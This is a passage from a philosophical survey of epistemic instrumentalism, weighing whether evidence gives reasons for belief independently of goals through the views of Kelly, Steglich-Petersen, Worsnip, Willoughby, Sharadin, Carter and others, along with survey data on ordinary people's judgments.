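Evidence for one proposition is also evidence for endless others. Steglich-Petersen borrows an example from Daniel Whiting, in which someone has evidence that the cakes are burning. The same evidence supports the belief that there are cakes, the belief that either the cakes are burning or Tolstoy wrote *Great Expectations*, and the belief that no monkey is dancing where the cakes are. Nobody could believe all such propositions, so it can't be true that we ought to. Steglich-Petersen adds that we aren't required to believe as many of them as we can, either. Gilbert Harman argued similarly in 1986, under the name of clutter avoidance, that people shouldn't fill their minds with trivial consequences of what they already believe.

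Steglich-Petersen infers that evidence by itself only makes a belief permissible. For every proposition, a person may believe it if and only if they have adequate evidence for it. A permission isn't a reason, since people may do countless things that they have no reason to do. The profile therefore allows the reader to believe that Humphrey was an only child but gives them no reason to. Likewise, Max may believe what his colleague says about the ending of the series, but he has no reason to want the truth about it this morning, so he has no reason to believe it.

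The rule still forbids the reader to conclude that Humphrey had three sisters. That prohibition is the main thing an instrumentalist must explain if they deny that the reader has a reason. Steglich-Petersen bases the rule on a requirement that our aims and actions fit together. Anyone who forms a belief to get the truth about something should either follow adequate evidence or give up the attempt, because no other feasible method is reasonably reliable.

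But a reader who never aimed at the truth about Humphrey doesn't break this requirement. Steglich-Petersen argues that a baseless belief in such cases is still a failure in a minimal, biological sense, because evolution selected the mechanisms that regulate our beliefs for their tendency to produce true ones. He considers this a "rather insignificant wrong" that everybody commits much of the time.

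Willoughby's objection to another theory, which derives the norms of belief from the function of beliefs, seems to apply here too. His body evolved to store fat, but he has plenty to eat and would prefer it not to, so this function gives him no reason to put on weight. Similarly, it is unclear why the reader should care about the function of beliefs. Steglich-Petersen can reply that he never claimed this function gave the reader a reason. But then ignoring clear evidence is a serious mistake for the gardener and hardly a mistake for the reader. That is plausible as an account of how much we would blame each of them, but less plausible as an account of how irrational they are, since both have taken in clear evidence and believed the opposite.

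### Whether evidence only permits belief

One of Worsnip's two objections to this argument is that whatever makes a belief permissible is already a reason for it. Some acts, such as tapping one's head ten seconds from now, are permissible only because nothing forbids them. Others need something in their favour. For example, someone may be permitted to become either an artist or a doctor, but only because they have good reasons for each career. Belief is like the choice of career, because a belief with nothing to support it isn't permissible. The profile is therefore a reason to believe that Humphrey was an only child, even if the reader doesn't have to believe it.

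Steglich-Petersen could reserve the word "reason" for what helps to make a belief required. But he would still have to explain why a reader who believes the profile because of what it reports has a good basis for that belief. The reader has neither the goal of learning about Humphrey nor a reason to have it, so the only explanation left is the biological function of belief.

Worsnip's other objection is that clutter avoidance applies only to questions people haven't considered. Most people have never wondered whether either grass is green or the moon is made of paper, and there is nothing wrong with having no attitude to it. But once someone is considering a question, failing to reach a conclusion counts as suspending judgment. If the evidence is decisive, suspending judgment and believing the opposite are both mistakes, so the person is required to believe what the evidence supports. Harman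 himself accepted that someone already considering a proposition can't sensibly refuse to believe it on the grounds that it would clutter their mind.

Steglich-Petersen finds a similar restriction on the norm that we ought to believe what is true arbitrary, since people could escape the obligation to believe something by ignoring the matter. But many requirements apply only to people who have put themselves in a certain position. Someone who never makes promises has none to keep, and this doesn't make promises less binding on everyone else.

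Kelly's distinction between looking for evidence and responding to it suggests a similar answer to the problem of clutter. Turning one's attention to a question is an action, and goals bear on whether it is worth taking. Nobody has a good reason to go through the endless consequences of the fact that the cakes are burning, but someone who does consider one of them, and has decisive evidence for it, may still have a reason to believe it.

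Another objection, from McGrath, is that instrumentalists explain badly how people base beliefs on reasons. In McGrath's example, someone sees the pouring rain and concludes that the planned picnic won't go ahead. They believe this because of the rain. On an instrumentalist view, however, the rain is a reason to believe it only if the person also has a suitable goal, or a reason to have one. On the face of it, the objection seems right about this case, because the person reasons straight from the rain to the picnic without considering why it would be good to know the truth about picnics.

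Steglich-Petersen's account may have an advantage in cases where a lot is at stake. In a standard example, Hannah drives past her bank on a Friday, sees long queues, and concludes that it will be open tomorrow because she remembers it being open on a Saturday a few weeks ago. Many philosophers think that this belief is rational if little depends on it, but not if she and her wife could lose their home unless they deposit their pay by Saturday, even though her evidence is the same in both cases. In *An Instrumentalist Explanation of Pragmatic Encroachment*, Steglich-Petersen argues that instrumentalists can explain this difference without allowing just any benefit to count. If a billionaire offered Hannah a million dollars to believe that an election had been rigged, the money wouldn't make the belief epistemically rational. But philosophers dispute whether the stakes affect what it is rational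 for Hannah to believe, and those who think they don't will deny that there is any difference for instrumentalism to explain.

### What other people need to know

The second group of replies starts from the fact that people get much of their information from one another. Grimm (2009), in a chapter also called *Epistemic Normativity*, thinks we need a more social view of the value of truth to explain why we criticise careless beliefs even on trivial subjects. A fact that means nothing to one person may be what somebody else needs, and nobody can tell in advance which facts others will need. For example, the next patient in the waiting room may be writing a book about politicians who were only children, and a reader who believed that Humphrey had three sisters might mislead that patient. On Grimm's view, then, the reader has a reason to get it right for other people's sake.

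In 2021 Michelle Dyke proposed that epistemic reasons come from the aims of groups. Individuals have these reasons because they are members, whether or not they share the aims. If the reader's community aims at an accurate picture of its world, including its politicians, then believing the profile serves that aim. The proposal also covers people who would rather not know something. Hannon and Woodard describe a husband, Alexei, who has very good evidence that his wife is having an affair. If he believes it, he will become cold towards her and she will leave. His own goals give him a reason to keep believing she is faithful, but the community's aim gives him a reason to accept the evidence. Dyke can therefore explain why the practical and epistemic reasons seem to be of different kinds, which is hard to explain if both come from Alexei's goals.

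Hannon and Woodard's own proposal concerns rules rather than particular beliefs. They argue that people need true beliefs but can't discover everything themselves, so they have to rely on what others tell them, which is safe only if the others form their beliefs responsibly. Following the philosopher Sinan Dogramaci, they point out that shared rules make this possible. If two people reason by the same rules, each can trust the other's conclusions without seeing the evidence, because they would have drawn the same conclusions from it. Communities therefore teach these rules to children, praise people who follow them, and stop trusting people who don't.

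A rule that stopped applying whenever someone lost interest in a subject would be of little use to people who rely on that person for information. So the rule about following evidence also applies to the reader in the waiting room. Hannon and Woodard add an idea from Bernard Williams, who argued that people are reliable sources of information only if they value accuracy and sincerity for their own sake. If he was right, it is useful for people to see the rules of belief as more than merely useful. That would explain why the rules seem to bind us regardless of what we want.

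The three proposals differ about the reader. Grimm and Dyke hold that the reader has a reason to believe the profile. Hannon and Woodard say only that the rule applies to the reader, and that others may criticise anyone who breaks it. The two also think that nearly everyone has practical reasons to follow the rules, such as keeping other people's trust. But they accept that someone could have no reason to follow the evidence and still ought to follow it.

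### Members who don't share the aim

*Does Social Epistemic Instrumentalism Secure the Normative Authority of Epistemic Rationality?* (2025) asks whether collective goals can explain the unconditional authority that epistemic norms seem to have. Willoughby thinks that Dyke's version can't. He says that belonging to a community with sexist ends wouldn't give a person any reason to pursue them. So membership isn't enough, and Dyke doesn't say what else connects the community's aim to the individual's reasons. Willoughby thinks many people do want to help their communities, as he wants to help other philosophers understand the world, but then the reason comes from the person's own goal.

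Dyke could reply that only worthwhile aims give members reasons. That would exclude the sexist aims, but then the reader would have a reason to believe the profile only if it is worthwhile for the community to have the truth about Humphrey's siblings. This brings back Steglich-Petersen's problem with trivial propositions. A community may well be as indifferent as its members. Probably nobody will ever want to know how many specks of dust are on a particular desk, for example. And if the community does care about Humphrey's family, other people can keep the record, so it loses nothing if one person in a waiting room has no opinion.

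Grimm's proposal has less trouble with unwilling members, because most people accept that they have some reason not to mislead others. But it depends on someone needing the information. For the reader who will never mention Humphrey again, that is about as unlikely as a quiz question. A remote chance of helping someone else seems to support a strong reason no better than a remote chance of helping oneself.

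Hannon and Woodard avoid Willoughby's objection by not claiming that the community's aims give everyone reasons. As a result, they answer only one of the two questions that Côté-Bouchard distinguished. They explain why the rule applies to the reader, but not why a reader with nothing to gain has any reason to follow it. They reply that we can criticise people without supposing that they have such a reason. They borrow an example from Williams, in which a man is so nasty to his wife that nothing could move him to treat her better. Williams held that the man may have no reason to be kinder, and that we can still call him nasty. Similarly, we can call someone lazy or dogmatic for ignoring the evidence.

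That is a fair account of how criticism works, but many rules allow us to criticise people who have no reason to follow them. A club may criticise a guest for wearing the wrong tie, even if he has no reason to care what the club thinks. Accepting this reply means giving up Kelly's claim that evidence gives the reader a reason to believe something.

### The last survivor and the asteroid

Social accounts also have trouble with people who have no community. Suppose a plague has killed everyone except one woman, who later finds the magazine in the waiting room. Nobody is left to ask her about Humphrey or to criticise her. Yet the profile seems to give her the same reason to believe he was an only child as it would have before the plague.

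Dyke could say that a community's aims survive its members, much as we may have reason to respect the wishes of the dead. But it would be strange if the survivor's reason to believe what she reads depended on the aims of dead people. Hannon and Woodard write that epistemic norms are "in force because they are enforced", but nobody is left to enforce them. Hannon and Woodard can reply that she learned the norms as a child and still feels bound by them. This explains why she will probably follow them, but not why stopping would be a mistake.

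Willoughby distrusts judgments about very unusual cases. His example is a brain that appears by chance in empty space, with no body and none of our goals, and he would bet that no norm requires it to follow the evidence. The survivor is much more like us. She has to find food and clean water, and good habits of thought will help her. An instrumentalist who appeals to individual goals can therefore say more about her than one who appeals to the goals of a group.

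A community might also prefer to believe something false. Suppose astronomers have conclusive evidence that an unstoppable asteroid will destroy the earth in a year, and everyone would rather spend that year believing that it will miss. This is a case of avoidance for the whole community, as the spoiled ending was for Max. If the community's goals determine what its members have reason to believe, they seem to have reason to believe that the asteroid will miss. But the astronomers' evidence still seems to be a reason to believe that it will hit.

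A defender could say that only the community's epistemic aims count, such as its aim of having accurate information. Instrumentalists who appeal to individuals can likewise count only Max's epistemic aims, but they then have to explain why those aims matter when Max would gladly set them aside for the day. The defender owes the same explanation for the community, which would gladly set its own epistemic aims aside for the year.

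Hannon and Woodard could answer that a rule of following the evidence is useful overall, even if it does harm in the asteroid case. But they reject this answer when other instrumentalists give it about individuals, comparing it to following a usually reliable map despite having good reason to think it will lead you astray. They also don't seem able to appeal to coordination, because people who all made the same exception for the asteroid could still predict one another's beliefs and trust one another's testimony on everything else. And if the community stopped criticising people who denied that the asteroid was coming, the norm would no longer seem to be in force.

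### Scott's return to individual goals

Jordan Scott's 2023 paper, *Should epistemic instrumentalists be more social?*, defends the individual version against these newer rivals. Scott argues that the social version neither solves the too-few-reasons problem nor fits the motives that draw people to instrumentalism. The second point seems right about at least one motive, which is that instrumentalism gives people a simple reason to follow the evidence: doing so gets them what they want. If following the evidence only gets the community what it wants, a person who doesn't share the community's aims can still ask why they should do it.

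Scott recommends answering indifference and avoidance separately, with the help of doxastic non-voluntarism, the view that people can't choose what to believe. This view could explain avoidance. Max can't decide not to believe his colleague, so telling him he would be better off without the belief gives him no advice he can follow. That may be why we count the spoiled episode as a reason for him to cover his ears but not as a reason against the belief.

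It is less clear how non-voluntarism would help with indifference. If the reader can't help believing the profile, they don't need a goal to move them to believe it. But they could still have a reason to believe it, and that reason need not come from a goal. Worsnip's tiger is a good reason to be afraid, even though people can't choose what to fear.

Dyke has since offered a new argument against most forms of instrumentalism. *Epistemic instrumentalism and the problem of epistemic blame* (2024) starts from the fact that we sometimes rightly blame people for what they believe. This is hard to explain if a bad belief is only a failure to pursue one's own goals. We might advise or pity a chess player who forgets to castle, but we wouldn't normally blame them. On a social account, someone who forms political beliefs from gut feeling spoils information that other people rely on, which gives those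 people grounds for complaint.

Scott allows that ideas from social epistemology can strengthen the individual version, and an individualist can say that careless believers sometimes harm others, who may then blame them. But this makes the blame depend on the harm, and we also criticise careless beliefs that harm no one. A social account does better because it explains why a community would encourage its members to criticise carelessness in general. This doesn't show, however, that the careless person had a reason to believe anything else. A community could have good grounds for blaming people who ignore evidence about Humphrey even if some of them had no reason to care about being right.

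## Replies that accept the missing reasons

Some instrumentalists stop looking for the missing goal and try to explain why the reader in the waiting room seems to have a reason to believe the profile but doesn't. In a 2018 paper, Sharadin gave up the claim that the reason to follow the evidence is universal. Sharadin thinks the reason is so widespread that we mistake it for a universal one, and calls this a debunking explanation because it explains why we make a judgment without implying that the judgment is true.

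### An embedded goal

Willoughby's version starts from health. Being healthy helps people build a career, keep up a relationship or dunk a basketball, so almost everyone has reason to exercise and eat vegetables, even those who never think about their health. He calls health an embedded goal, meaning one that promotes many of a person's other goals, whatever they are. It gives steadier reasons than passing wishes do. Someone who feels like a walk after work has a reason to put on sunscreen, but loses that reason if they decide to watch television instead. Their health gives them a reason to walk either way.

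Some goals are more deeply embedded than others. Most people today have a use for money, but a prehistoric woman had none. She still needed to gather resources, as almost any creature with goals does, so that goal is more deeply embedded than earning money. Willoughby thinks following the norms of belief is among our most deeply embedded goals. Aliens would have it too, if they wanted a variety of things and used beliefs to guide their behaviour.

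People can have an embedded goal without being aware of it. A child playing chess for the first time wants to win, and castling would help, even though the child has never heard of it. Willoughby uses this point to answer an objection from Matthew Lockard, who pointed out that young children and animals seem able to believe things rationally even though they lack the concept of truth and so can't want true beliefs.

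Earlier instrumentalists each chose one benefit of following the evidence and tried to find it in every case. Willoughby combines the benefits, including social ones such as earning people's trust and not being patronised. No single benefit is always present, but together they cover nearly every situation an ordinary person meets.

The benefits of following the evidence don't extend to every possible situation, and neither do the benefits of health. Being healthy may do nothing for someone in constant, extreme pain who wants only for the pain to end. Yet we talk as if health were always worth having. We tell people to exercise without adding "if you want to be healthy", and "it's healthy" is enough to explain why someone has gone for a run. Willoughby suggests that we treat evidence in the same way. The rule of thumb that evidence always gives people reasons works so well that we go on applying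 it in the few cases where it fails, and the only harm this does is to make our philosophical theories somewhat less accurate.

Willoughby's own example of such a case is a version of Max whose only goal is to believe that the character in his series survives. If this Max ignores what his colleague told him, Willoughby says, he is practically rational but neither epistemically rational nor epistemically irrational. Willoughby supposes that most philosophers would disagree, but he thinks they are extending a useful rule too far by applying it to someone so unusual.

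It is less clear what Willoughby's account implies about the reader in the waiting room, who has the normal range of goals and so should have the embedded goal of following the evidence. Perhaps this goal gives the reader a reason to believe the profile even if they gain nothing by it. But then a generally useful policy would be giving someone a reason in a case where it isn't useful, and Willoughby rejected that idea when other instrumentalists proposed it. Alternatively, the reason might be only as strong as this one belief's contribution to the larger goal, which would make it very weak, just as one walk contributes only a little to a person's health. Skipping one walk is hardly a mistake, whereas it seems a plain mistake to read that Humphrey was an only child and conclude that he had three sisters. So even with ordinary people, Willoughby has to attribute most of the reason's apparent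 strength to the rule of thumb.

### Why the judgment survives the exceptions

People usually stop applying a rule of thumb when somebody points out an exception. Yet we go on thinking that evidence about Russell's handedness would give Kelly a reason, even after he tells us he doesn't care. Sharadin sees that a debunking explanation has to account for this, and suggests two ways it could.

One suggestion draws on Dogramaci's work on shared rules of reasoning. When we call a belief rational, we ordinarily mean that anyone in the same position would be rational to hold it, which helps us rely on one another's conclusions. If we allowed that a belief could be rational for one person because of their peculiar interests, calling it rational would no longer convey this. So we are reluctant to recognise exceptions even when we meet them.

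Sharadin also suggests that we are bad at identifying exceptions. Exceptions are rare, and when we think we have found one, we may have overlooked one of the reader's goals, or a chain of beliefs that connects Humphrey's siblings to something the reader cares about. Such an oversight is much more likely than a genuine exception, so a modest person will hesitate to claim to have found one.

Sharadin thinks this point about overlooked goals is the more decisive of the two, but it seems the weaker. If people were worried about overlooked goals, they would say that the reader may have a reason, and probably a slight one. Instead, they say that the reader has a strong reason. Coordination explains this better, because a rule that helps people rely on one another should apply just as strongly to the bored visitor who picks up Russell's letter as to the biographer who spent a week looking for it.

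But coordination explains only why it is useful to judge that the visitor has a reason, and a useful judgment can also be true. Anyone who says this judgment is false needs a separate argument that reasons come from goals. Sharadin acknowledges that the 2018 paper doesn't offer one. The paper shows that instrumentalists can accommodate Kelly's cases, but it gives others little reason to become instrumentalists.

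Sharadin denies that this approach turns talk about rational belief into a useful fiction. Fictionalists about morality think moral claims are systematically false, but on Sharadin's view most claims that a belief is irrational are true, because people nearly always have a reason to follow the evidence.

### Epistemic reasons without authority

Debunking explanations imply that most people are wrong to think the reader has an epistemic reason to believe the profile. Another reply avoids this implication by accepting that the reader has such a reason but denying that it has any authority over them. Worsnip rejects this reply but thinks it may be the best available version of instrumentalism.

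On this version, when we talk about epistemic reasons we take the goal of believing the truth for granted, much as we assume that a player wants to win when we talk about good chess moves. Worsnip's definition is that someone has an epistemic reason to believe a proposition if and only if they would have a robust reason to believe it if they had the goal of believing the truth. Robust reasons, which Maguire and Woods call authoritative, bear on what a person ought to believe overall. The reader doesn't want the truth about Humphrey, but would have a robust reason to believe the profile if they did. They therefore have an epistemic reason to believe it now, though they may have no robust reason.

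But we can define other kinds of reason in the same way. Suppose someone "counter-epistemically" ought to believe whatever they ought to believe if their only goal were to believe falsehoods and avoid truths. The reader then has an excellent counter-epistemic reason to conclude that Humphrey had three sisters, but nobody would criticise them for ignoring it. Worsnip argues that if epistemic reasons amount to no more than counter-epistemic ones, a reader who ignores the profile is no more open to criticism than one who ignores the counter-epistemic reason. In that case, it is doubtful whether this version improves on saying that the reader has no reason.

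Defenders can reply that two standards may be equally easy to define without being equally worth caring about. Nearly everyone has robust reasons to care about the truth on most subjects, and hardly anyone has such reasons to care about believing falsehoods. That would explain why people ordinarily ask for epistemic reasons and never for counter-epistemic ones. But it doesn't explain why the two seem so different in the waiting room, where the reader has no robust reason to care about either. To explain that, these instrumentalists have to add that people carry over their attitudes from ordinary cases, which is Willoughby's explanation again. So they too think people are making a mistake, because on this view people are right that the reader has an epistemic reason but wrong to feel that it has authority over someone with nothing to gain.

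### Beliefs and basketball shots

Instrumentalists would have a better answer to Worsnip if beliefs were subject to the standard of truth simply because they are beliefs. In *Epistemic Normativity is not Independent of our Goals*, Carter defends a theory of this kind that builds on Ernest Sosa's work.

Carter treats a belief as an attempt to get something right, and evaluates it as we might a basketball shot. A shot is successful if it goes in, competent if the player throws it in a way that reliably works, and apt if it goes in because the player threw it competently. A belief can be true by luck, as when a wild throw goes in, or justified but false, as when a competent throw misses. It counts as knowledge if it is true because the believer formed it competently.

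None of this implies that the player should have taken the shot. An assassin who hits the target from a hundred feet may have made an excellent shot, even with no good reason to shoot. We call it excellent in the same limited sense in which a sharp knife is a good knife. Carter thinks epistemic standards work the same way. They determine how good a belief is as a belief, but don't give anyone a reason to hold it. Carter calls norms that do give such reasons "substantive" and holds that there are "no substantive epistemic norms". One argument for this is that some truths, such as the number of grains of sand on a beach, seem to have no value.

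This suggests an answer to the puzzle about counter-epistemic reasons. Believing something is an attempt to get it right, so a reader who concludes that Humphrey had three sisters has made a bad attempt. Philosophers can define a standard of falsehood, but no ordinary mental state aims at falsehood the way belief aims at truth.

Some philosophers doubt that beliefs aim at anything. Carter quotes Ralph Wedgwood's remark that "beliefs are not little archers armed with little bows and arrows", and replies that the people who hold beliefs can be archers. Someone who sets out to settle a question intends to get the answer right through competence rather than luck. A driver who registers that a car has just passed has no such intention. In that case the aim is only the function of such beliefs, and the same is probably true of the belief that the reader forms while leafing through the magazine.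 The aim on which the standard depends therefore needn't be anything the reader wants.

That makes it debatable whether the theory is still a form of instrumentalism. Carter calls it instrumentalism, but agrees with Worsnip, against Kornblith, that no substantive epistemic norm depends on our goals. Worsnip thinks such norms exist independently of our goals, whereas Carter thinks there are none.

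Carter does allow substantive norms about which questions to pursue and how much time to spend on them. Gathering evidence is like lining up a putt, and forming a belief is like hitting the ball. Someone who fills their mind with trivial facts may be wasting their life, but this doesn't make any of those beliefs a worse attempt at the truth. Kelly similarly distinguished looking for evidence from responding to it, but he thought evidence gives people real reasons once they have it.

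One problem for the comparison is that a player who holds on to the ball hasn't taken a bad shot. Suppose the reader considers whether the sentence about Humphrey is true, sees no reason to doubt it, and still forms no opinion. This seems to be a mistake, but unless suspending judgment is itself a kind of attempt, the reader hasn't made an attempt for us to evaluate.

Worsnip objects that beliefs differ from shots in a more basic way. A belief responds to a proposition, and a proposition can merit belief, much as a tiger can merit fear, whereas a basketball doesn't merit a good shot. Worsnip accepts that the standards for shots don't give anyone a reason to shoot, but thinks that whatever makes a proposition merit belief also gives people a real reason to believe it. Carter could agree that propositions are unlike basketballs and still ask why someone who doesn't care about a proposition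 should have a reason to believe it just because it merits belief.

### What the standards require and why they matter

Sharadin (2022), in *Epistemic Instrumentalism Explained*, also separates what makes a belief epistemically correct from why correctness matters. Some instrumentalists think that epistemic requirements vary with what is good for the believer, so that after reading the same profile, a biographer of Humphrey might be required to believe it while the reader in the waiting room is not. Sharadin rejects this view on the ground that it fails as an explanation, whereas Kelly objects that it gives the wrong verdicts about particular cases. Sharadin defends instrumentalism only as an account of why epistemic correctness matters, which is compatible with different theories of what correctness requires.

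This is close to what Côté-Bouchard calls source-instrumentalism. Côté-Bouchard mentions etiquette as a domain whose rules don't necessarily give people reasons to follow them. If Sharadin is right, the standards for beliefs are similar, although people far more often have reason to meet them. Kelly could then be right that the standards require the reader to believe the profile, but wrong that the reader must have a reason to comply.

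Sharadin's view makes instrumentalism easier to defend, but it explains less. It answers only one of the two questions McGrath distinguished, namely why we should care about meeting epistemic norms. On this view, the profile could still support the belief about Humphrey for reasons unrelated to anyone's goals, which is a large part of what Kelly wanted to defend.

Willoughby makes a related complaint about an earlier proposal of Sharadin's. In 2019, Sharadin suggested that instrumentalists should claim only that whenever people have an epistemic reason to believe something, they also have an instrumental reason to. They needn't say whether these are the same reason. Willoughby objects that this avoids saying what epistemic reasons are, which is the question that interests most people in the debate.

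Patrick Bondy separates what epistemic rationality is from whether we ought to believe what our evidence supports. According to Syndicate's *Symposium Introduction*, he holds that each category of reasons has its own kind of rationality, and that "epistemic rationality" is just the name for the kind that goes with evidence. This kind doesn't depend on goals that anyone has or ought to have, so his account of it isn't instrumentalist.

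### What people outside philosophy think

Debunking explanations assume that people generally share Kelly's judgment, and Willoughby said it was worth testing how widely they do. Müller and Díaz have since run two online surveys, of 189 and 301 people in the United States.

Each participant read one of three stories. In one, a reliable friend who has become obsessed with Delaware grabs Nancy by the shoulders and tells her that the official state beverage is milk. In another, Francine walks past an old tree in a park and notices a sign naming the family who gave it to the city. In the third, Romy overhears two strangers settling a bet about the 323rd entry in the phone directory of Wichita, Kansas. None of the women has any interest in what she learns.

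Participants then marked four statements about the woman as true or false, to show whether they accepted the case as Kelly would describe it. Many did not:

| Unexpected answer | First survey (of 189) | Second survey (of 301) |
|---|---|---|
| She is interested in finding out the truth | 13 | 20 |
| She prefers a true belief about it to a false one | 69 | 106 |
| A true belief would promote other goals of hers | 24 | 61 |
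| She doesn't have reliable information | 50 | 65 |
| At least one of these | 109 | 174 |

In both surveys, over a third of participants thought the character in the story preferred to have a true belief, though very few thought she was interested in finding out the truth. This fits Sosa's suggestion that people would rather the beliefs they have were true, even if they don't want more of them. It also supports Willoughby's view that real cases of complete indifference are rarer than philosophers suppose. But participants were describing a fictional character after reading that she didn't care, so their answers are weak evidence about what indifferent people prefer. Those who thought she lacked reliable information were also rejecting a part of the story that both instrumentalists and their opponents accept.

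Müller and Díaz excluded participants who thought she was interested, preferred a true belief, or lacked reliable information. They kept those who thought a true belief would promote her other goals, because many instrumentalists think so too. This left 88 people in the first survey and 152 in the second, who rated further statements from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). The correlations below show how closely people's ratings of each statement were related to their ratings of "she ought to believe it", where 1 would be a perfect match and 0 no relationship.

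| Statement, in brief | First survey: mean | Correlation with "ought" | Second survey: mean | Correlation with "ought" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| She ought to believe it | 5.50 | – | 5.63 | – |
| She should prefer to follow the available information | 4.99 | 0.55 | 4.70 | 0.39 |
| Trust within the community, or following information, is valued | 5.69 | 0.37 | 4.05 | 0.14 |
| She ought to follow the information whatever her preferences | 4.39 | 0.38 | 4.82 | 0.27 |
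| Not following it could lead her to make bad decisions later | 4.32 | 0.05 | – | – |
| Not following it could lead to other, harmful false beliefs | 3.93 | 0.13 | – | – |

The participants who remained generally shared Kelly's judgment. In the first survey they agreed even more strongly that the woman had reasons to believe what she had learned, with a mean of 6.19. Of the other statements, only the one that she should prefer to follow the available information predicted agreement that she ought to believe it in both surveys, controlling for the rest. Müller and Díaz take this to favour instrumentalists who appeal to goals that people ought to have.

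The surveys give that reply only weak support. A correlation doesn't show which judgment explains the other. People may first judge that Nancy ought to believe her friend, and then infer that she should prefer to follow the information she has. The statement in the first survey included the words "for whatever reason", so Kelly could agree with it and say that she should have this preference because evidence gives people reasons regardless of their goals.

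Müller and Díaz think this alternative explanation is less plausible, partly because participants agreed less with the statement that she ought to follow the information whatever her preferences. That was true in the first survey, but in the second they agreed with it slightly more (4.82 to 4.70). Neither survey asked why she should have the preference, so the results don't show that participants thought she had a practical reason to want the truth, as Steglich-Petersen's version requires.

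The surveys also don't test Kelly's claim that Nancy's reason is as strong as it would be if she cared, because none of the stories is about someone who does care. Researchers could test it by adding a version in which Nancy is about to enter a quiz on state symbols and comparing the ratings.

Willoughby and Sharadin both expect people to share Kelly's judgment, so that result doesn't count against them. The responses to the statements about bad consequences are harder for them to explain. Participants were close to neutral about whether ignoring the information could harm the woman, and their answers barely correlated with whether they thought she ought to believe it. If people judged that she ought to believe it because they expected the belief to be useful, the correlation should have been stronger. Willoughby can reply that people learned the rule because it is useful but no longer think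 about its usefulness when they apply it. That is plausible, but surveys of adults can't easily test it. Studies of how children come to make these judgments might be more informative.

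## The view that evidence gives reasons whatever one's goals

Perhaps the reader in the waiting room seems to have a reason to believe the profile because they do have one, whatever their goals. Kelly's cases support this view but don't explain where such a reason would come from. Worsnip offers an explanation that starts from attitudes other than belief.

### Attitudes and what merits them

People have reasons for hope, regret, shame and admiration, as well as for beliefs and actions. Instrumentalists are often proud of having a single account of reasons for belief and action. Worsnip thinks it matters more to have a single account of reasons for belief and for these other attitudes. Believing something is more like fearing something than like raising a hand, because belief and fear are both stances a person takes towards an object, which in the case of belief is a proposition.

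An attitude is fitting when its object merits it. In Worsnip's example, a tiger merits fear even if it can smell fear and is more likely to attack a frightened person. Worsnip holds that anything that bears on whether an attitude is fitting is a reason for or against that attitude. Evidence bears on whether a proposition merits belief, so on this view it gives people reasons for belief. Philosophers disagree about whether a belief is fitting when it is true or when the evidence supports it, but Worsnip's account is compatible with both views.

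Goals do not explain our reasons for these other attitudes, such as regret and fear, very well. Hardly anyone has the goal of regretting all and only the things that are regrettable. Practical goals don't explain these reasons much better. Worsnip, writing before the 2024 American election, imagines someone who fears that state legislatures will use bogus claims of fraud to overturn the result. The fear makes this person miserable and does nothing to prevent the outcome. An instrumentalist about fear would have to tell them there is no reason to be afraid. But we normally say that only when the outcome is unlikely or wouldn't be bad.

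The comparison with fear is weak in one respect, because fitting fear may only be permitted, whereas evidence seems to require belief. A zookeeper who knows exactly how dangerous the tiger is but stays calm in front of it doesn't seem to be making a mistake, while someone who considers decisive evidence and stays unconvinced does. Worsnip's point that people who are considering a question can't avoid taking some attitude to it helps explain this difference. Decisive evidence makes every attitude except belief the wrong one, but the zookeeper doesn't have to replace fear with another attitude that the tiger doesn't merit.

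### Separating the evidence from the benefits

On Worsnip's account, the profile gives the reader a reason because it bears on whether Humphrey was an only child, which it does even though the reader doesn't care. The account also explains why Russell's letter gives the bored visitor as strong a reason as it gives the biographer, since the letter is equally good evidence for both.

Max's case works the same way. His colleague's reliability is relevant to whether the character dies, but Max's plans for the evening aren't. He therefore has a strong reason to believe his colleague and no epistemic reason not to. The fact that he will enjoy the episode less is a reason to cover his ears beforehand, just as the tiger's sense of smell is a reason to try to calm down.

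Worsnip defines epistemic reasons as those that bear on whether a belief is fitting. The employee with an anxiety disorder has good evidence that they may soon lose their job, and this is an epistemic reason to believe it. The belief would make them ill, but that is not an epistemic reason against it. Worsnip leaves open whether it is a reason of another kind. Philosophers call such considerations wrong-kind reasons, and Leary (2021), in *Banks, Bosses, and Bears*, describes a debate between pragmatists and anti-pragmatists over whether practical considerations can be genuine reasons for belief.

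If practical considerations can be reasons for belief as well as evidence, we need an account of how the two kinds of reason combine. Steglich-Petersen and Skipper, in *An Instrumentalist Account of How to Weigh Epistemic and Practical Reasons*, argue that instrumentalism can solve this problem, which others have thought intractable. Instrumentalists seem to have an advantage because, if both kinds of reason come from ends, we can ask how much each end matters. If evidence gives reasons whatever one's goals, it is harder to see how to compare its strength with the badness of a month of anxiety for an employee. An anti-pragmatist can avoid the comparison by saying that the anxiety gives the employee reasons only for actions, such as leaving a manager's email unopened until they have some support.

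### Which principle is basic

Worsnip compares two principles:

- **(E)** When someone's evidence supports a proposition, they have a strong reason to believe it.
- **(G)** When believing a proposition would further someone's goals, they have a strong reason to believe it.

Instrumentalists try to explain (E) by appealing to (G), but they say very little about why (G) is true. Worsnip sees no reason to think (G) is any less mysterious than (E), since both principles state a condition under which someone has a strong reason to believe something.

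Worsnip doesn't find (G) obvious, though an instrumentalist might reply that it is. Many philosophers deny that adopting a goal is enough to give someone a strong reason to pursue it. The would-be arsonist, for example, may have no reason to buy petrol. Even if (G) were more obvious than (E), that wouldn't make it fit better into a scientific picture of the world.

Another answer is that (E), unlike (G), mentions evidential support, which is harder to find in nature than goals and what furthers them. But instrumentalists need evidential support too. They think that someone who wants to know when the café opens should follow the evidence about its opening hours, so there must be facts about what that evidence supports, and they don't derive those facts from anyone's goals.

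A better reply for instrumentalists is that nearly everyone already accepts something like (G) for actions, so (E) is an extra principle, and an unexplained norm counts against any theory. Willoughby accordingly says that instrumentalism should offer, among other things, a less suspicious metaphysics. Cowie also objects that those who accept (E) as basic leave it a coincidence that following the evidence is useful.

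Fittingness reduces the first disadvantage. If whatever makes an attitude fitting is a reason for it, (E) follows from a general principle that also covers fear and regret, so it is no longer a separate principle. Worsnip then needs one principle for attitudes and perhaps another for actions. Instrumentalists need only one in total, but to keep it they must deny that the tiger's teeth give a person who would be safer without fear any reason to be afraid, which seems a serious drawback for the sake of one fewer principle.

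But Worsnip's general principle is itself unexplained. A critic may suspect that "this proposition merits belief" is just another way of saying there is a reason to believe it. The comparison with fear adds some content, because it shows that the reasons for an attitude depend on what its object is like, not on what the attitude would achieve. But it doesn't explain why anyone should have the attitudes that things merit, and Worsnip simply holds that fittingness is normative in itself.

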